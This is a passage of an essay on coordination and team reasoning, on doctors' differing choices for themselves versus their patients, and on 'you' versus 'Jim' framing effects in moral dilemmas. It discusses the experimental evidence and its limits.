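Experiments show that people can coordinate very well without talking. In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked people in Britain to name a flower. About a third said "rose" when they could name any flower they liked, but about two-thirds did when they were trying to match an unknown partner's answer. In Hi-Lo games, almost everyone chooses Hi.

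But this is weak evidence that people reason as a team. Someone who thinks his partner is equally likely to push or not should push, because pushing is worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3. If he expects his partner to reason this far, he has even more reason to push. Neither of them has to ask what "we" should do. In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues tested team reasoning against the rival view that people guess what others would choose if they gave it little thought, using games in which the two views predict different choices. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported the rival view. They concluded that how people reason depends on the context.

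Larger groups often fail to coordinate. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people each choose a whole number from 1 to 7. In each round a player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7, but only 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Fewer than a third of the players chose 7 in the first round. After ten rounds most of them were choosing 1, and the lowest number was 1 in every group. Pairs who stayed together usually reached 7.

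These players were earning money for themselves, and someone who chose 7 when another player chose 1 received only 10 cents. Players who all wanted only to maximise the group's total earnings would also have had reason to choose 1 if they expected anyone else to, because when one player chooses 1, any higher choice by another player reduces the total. Like Whiff and Poof, they could have ended up with the worst of the matching outcomes while each responded correctly to the others.

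Bacharach's theory may explain why people push without showing that they ought to. He thought that whether people see a situation as a problem for "us" depends on how it strikes them, not on a decision they reach by reasoning. If Poof does not see it that way, we cannot conclude from this theory alone that he has reasoned badly. Under Regan's theory, Poof should be ready to cooperate, but he would have to accept that theory first.

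The result also depends on who belongs to the team. Jones and Smith might ask what the two of them should do for the boys and agree to help each other's sons. But Jones might instead ask what he and Tommy's mother should do, and Smith might ask the same about himself and John's mother. Each couple could then reason perfectly as a team and still help only its own son, and the boys would again get 2 units each.

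## Doctors choosing for themselves and for their patients

Philosophers can decide what values the people in their examples have. When two real people choose differently, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about what matters or are only in different positions. An experimenter can make some progress by randomly assigning each person in a group a position to imagine.

Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, asked some American primary care doctors to imagine that they were ill and choose a treatment. They asked the others to imagine that a patient had the same illness and recommend one.

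### Four deaths or four disabilities

One scenario concerned colon cancer. According to Healio's *Survey* (2011), both available operations cured 80 per cent of patients without complications. With the first operation, 16 per cent died within two years and 4 per cent lived with a complication. The complications were a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body), chronic diarrhoea, an intermittent bowel obstruction and a wound infection, each affecting 1 per cent of patients. The second operation caused no complications, but 20 per cent died.

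In the other scenario, a new strain of bird flu put 30 per cent of infected people in hospital and killed 10 per cent. An experimental treatment halved both risks but itself killed 1 per cent of patients and permanently paralysed 4 per cent. The total risk of death was therefore 6 per cent with the treatment and 10 per cent without it.

| Scenario | Doctors who received it | Doctors who replied | Chose the option with more deaths for themselves | Recommended that option to a patient |
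|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 500 | 242 (48%) | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Bird flu | 1,600 | 698 (44%) | 62.9% | 48.5% |

In both scenarios, the odds that a doctor recommended the option with more deaths were 0.55 times the odds that a doctor chose it personally. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.41 to 0.75 for bird flu and 0.31 to 0.99 for cancer. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the cancer result is only just statistically significant.

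The two scenarios pose nearly the same problem. In each, the option with fewer deaths saves four more people in a hundred but leaves four with an unpleasant condition. MJA InSight+ (2011) pointed out that preferring death to disability need not be irrational, and some people would rather die than be paralysed. It is harder to defend that preference in the case of the cancer operations. A doctor who chose the operation with more deaths for herself had to think that the four complications were, on average, worse than death. If a wound infection is minor, she had to think the other three were, on average, about a third worse than death. More than a third of the doctors chose this operation for themselves, and almost a quarter recommended it to patients.

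### Why chance had to assign the questions

Random assignment gives a doctor who fears disability more than death the same chance of receiving either version of the question. In two large groups, such doctors will be about equally common, and the groups' values will be alike on average. If the groups' choices differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the position they had to imagine. The researchers could instead have compared the treatments doctors had when they were really ill with the treatments they had recommended to patients. But doctors who fall ill may be older than other doctors, or have different views about disability, and either could explain a difference.

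However, random assignment balanced only the groups of doctors who received each version, and fewer than half the doctors replied. If those who most dreaded disability were more likely to throw away a questionnaire about their own cancer, the two groups of respondents no longer had the same values on average. Ubel told Reuters Health that he believed the findings represented most American physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Physicians often don't take their own treatment advice*, but whether the two groups remained comparable is a separate question.

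Averages also don't show how many individual doctors would have changed their answers. In the cancer scenario, the figures are consistent with anywhere from 13 to 62 doctors in 100 doing so. If it was 13, all of them would have chosen the second operation for themselves and the first for a patient. If it was 62, then 38 would have differed in that direction and 24 in the other.

### What the change of position might have done

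Ubel and colleagues concluded that making a recommendation changes how doctors think about medical choices. But the doctors who imagined a patient were both thinking about someone else's illness and giving advice instead of deciding. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences, and it leaves at least three explanations open.

Doctors may have made assumptions about what patients want. A doctor knows how much she would hate a colostomy, but she knows nothing about an imaginary patient and may suppose that most people put survival first. She could then follow a single rule, "do what the person with the illness would want", and still choose differently for herself and for the patient. Her position would matter because of what she knew, as it did for Jackson's doctor with the three drugs.

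Perhaps, instead, doctors have different reasons when they advise. Gupta (2011), in *What Would You Do, Doc?*, notes that their training discourages them from making value judgements for other people, and suggests that they can be more candid in their own case because they do not have to explain themselves to anyone. In studies of end-of-life care, doctors chose palliative care for themselves more often than for their patients, and *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* suggests that this is because they have to consider social norms, the health system and the family when they decide for a patient. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* adds that people who choose for others may be blamed if things go badly. Some of these reasons are better than others. A doctor ought to be able to justify her advice to the patient, but if she recommends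 the first operation to avoid blame, she is protecting herself.

The third possibility is bias. In *Physicians don't always choose same treatment they'd recommend for patients* (Moyer, 2011), Ubel said that doctors making a recommendation can set aside emotions that would mislead them. He did not think this always made their advice better, since a surgeon, for example, may be too inclined to recommend surgery. Timothy Quill, who co-wrote an editorial on the study, advised doctors who would choose one treatment for themselves but recommend another to check themselves for bias.

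It is not obvious whether doctors should correct the choice they would make for themselves or the one they would recommend to patients. The editorial suggested that doctors may be better than patients at imagining how well patients could adapt to a disability, but can imagine how much suffering it might bring only when they think of themselves. If so, doctors notice something from each position that they miss from the other, and they should compare the two, much as Sen recommends comparing observations. MJA InSight+ instead suggested that doctors who are ill should ask what they would recommend to a patient.

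### Choosing for other people

Zikmund-Fisher had worked on an earlier experiment that did not involve disability. People imagined a flu epidemic that gave them a 10 per cent chance of dying. A vaccine would protect them completely from the flu but carried a 5 per cent risk of death. Their choices about the vaccine depended on whether they imagined deciding for themselves or acting as a parent, a doctor or a medical director, Patient Care Online reported. According to Infection Control Today, the researchers thought that people decided better for others than for themselves.

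This is stronger evidence of error than the later study provides, because a preference for death over disability can't justify refusing the vaccine. Both options carry only a risk of death, and one risk is twice the other. The earlier study also casts doubt on the idea that people decide better for others because they feel less emotion. Participants reported more emotion when deciding for a child or a patient than for themselves.

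*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, a meta-analysis by Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. It found no overall difference between how much risk people took for themselves and how much they took for others. The result depended on what the decision was about and how the researchers described it. In decisions about personal relationships, for instance, people were more cautious for themselves than for others. The overall average can therefore hide real differences in opposite directions.

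Doctors do not always press harder for their patients' survival than for their own. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* asked people about an intensive cancer therapy with a 1 per cent chance of benefit. Among healthy people, 10 per cent would accept it for themselves and 21 per cent would recommend it to a patient. Among doctors, 7 per cent would accept it and 3 per cent would recommend it.

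One reason for this variety may be that people hold different standards for choosing on someone else's behalf. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* describes work by Stone and Allgaier, who found that people valued risk-taking in minor relationship decisions but not in the other kinds of decisions they studied. In those relationship decisions, people thought it more inappropriate to choose the cautious option for someone else than for oneself. This suggests that some of these differences come from a norm people accept rather than from carelessness, although they could be wrong to accept it.

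### "You" or "Jim"

Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, asked undergraduates about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless a bystander throws a switch and sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. The students said whether it would be morally permissible to throw the switch. The only difference between the versions they read was whether the bystander was "you" or "John".

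In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) gave the same case to professional philosophers at a conference. They also gave students and philosophers Williams's story of a visitor who can save nineteen captives by shooting one. The visitor was either "you" or "Jim", and they asked whether the visitor was morally obligated to shoot.

| Judgement | People who answered | Agreed about "you" | Agreed about "Jim" or "John" |
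|---|---|---|---|
| The visitor is obligated to shoot | 40 students | 19% | 53% |
| The visitor is obligated to shoot | 62 philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| The bystander may throw the switch | Students in Nadelhoffer and Feltz | 65% | 90% |
| The bystander may throw the switch | 49 philosophers | 89% | 64% |

Students were more willing to endorse the killing when someone else would do it, while philosophers were more willing when they would do it themselves. Nadelhoffer and Feltz called the students' pattern a bias in which we hold other people to different standards than we would hold ourselves to in the same situation. Tobia and colleagues thought the philosophers' answers undermined the claim that philosophers' moral intuitions are more reliable than other people's.

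The trolley results are harder to defend than the doctors' answers. Choosing an operation and recommending one are different acts, so a doctor may have different reasons for each. But in both versions of the trolley case, the question is what the person at the switch may do. Some people think an onlooker may hope that someone breaks a moral rule, but even they agree that the onlooker and the person acting should reach the same verdict about what that person may do.

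Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, answers that the two versions may describe different people. A reader knows a lot about her own motives, emotions and abilities and almost nothing about Jim's. She might be sure that shooting someone would ruin her life, or doubt that she could do it, and have no such beliefs about Jim. Facts like these could affect what each of them ought to do.

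Tobia and colleagues had considered a version of this reply, on which philosophers think they have better motives than Jim or a stronger duty to take on hard tasks. They answered that a defender would have to show that philosophers believe this about themselves and are right, and they noted some evidence that ethicists behave no better than other people. Demaree-Cotton's version does not require anyone to feel superior to Jim, but it has trouble explaining the reversal. Knowing more about oneself than about Jim would have to make students less willing to endorse the killing and philosophers more willing, in both dilemmas. The special reason that Thomas attributes to doers has the same problem, since it would explain why students judged "you" less obligated to shoot but not why philosophers judged "you" more obligated.

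The evidence may be too weak to need such explanations. The student percentages for the visitor fit 4 people out of 21 and 10 out of 19. If those were the counts, one more yes in the first group would have made the difference statistically insignificant. Cova and colleagues repeated Nadelhoffer and Feltz's experiment for a project published in 2018 and did not find the original result.

If the effects are real, they may still leave most people's judgements unchanged. Demaree-Cotton collected studies in which the order or wording of a moral question affected the answers, and estimated that on average about 80 per cent of people would have answered the same way under either version. For the four results in the table, her figures range from 66 to 75 per cent. Her method assumes that nobody would have changed their answer against the general trend, so the true figures could be lower. Rehren and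 Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that we cannot measure the extent of these effects by giving each person only one version. They gave the same people more than one, and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

People may agree more about which features of a case matter than about what to do. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh reports an earlier finding that framing did not affect people's judgements about which features of a case are morally relevant. A student could therefore say in both versions of a case that the captive's death counts against shooting, but give it more weight when she imagines holding the gun.

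### Telling an error from a real difference

If the gap between doctors' choices and their advice is an error, many doctors should want to change one of their answers when they see both. A researcher could test this by showing doctors the two cancer questions side by side and asking those who answered them differently to explain why. If most of them changed an answer without learning anything new about the patient, that would favour the first interpretation. If they kept both answers and gave a reason they would accept from any other doctor, that would favour the second. It would not prove the second, because people can be attached to bad reasons, and the captain who spared gentlemen's sons could also have given reasons for what he did.

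The researcher could also tell doctors what the patient wants. Suppose a doctor would choose the second operation for herself, and her patient dreads a colostomy exactly as she does. If the gap disappears when doctors know this, it came from their assumptions about patients, and they were applying the same standard to their patients as to themselves. If it remains, the researcher could ask them to choose for an unconscious patient who has left instructions expressing the same wishes and whose family will never learn who decided. If the gap disappeared then, it probably came from the pressures of giving advice. If it still remained, it would look like bias, since the doctors would have no obvious reason left to treat the patient differently from themselves.

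That would still not show which answer was biased. It would help to ask people who live with a colostomy or paralysis whether they would rather have died. If very few said yes, doctors who chose the higher risk of death for themselves probably underestimated how well they would adapt.

For the dilemmas, a researcher could describe Jim as having the reader's own age, training and temperament. If readers then judged Jim as they judged themselves, Demaree-Cotton would probably be right that they had been responding to their assumptions about him. If they still judged him differently, and the difference still ran in opposite directions for students and philosophers, it would be hard to see what real difference between acting and watching both groups could be responding to.

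Until someone runs such tests, there is a stronger case that the doctors' gap is partly legitimate, because a doctor who knows nothing about a patient's wishes has good reason not to impose her own. Patients can allow for the gap by asking both "What would you do?" and "What do you recommend for me?" In the bird flu scenario, about 63 doctors in 100 would have said they would refuse the treatment themselves, but only about 49 would have recommended that the patient refuse it.
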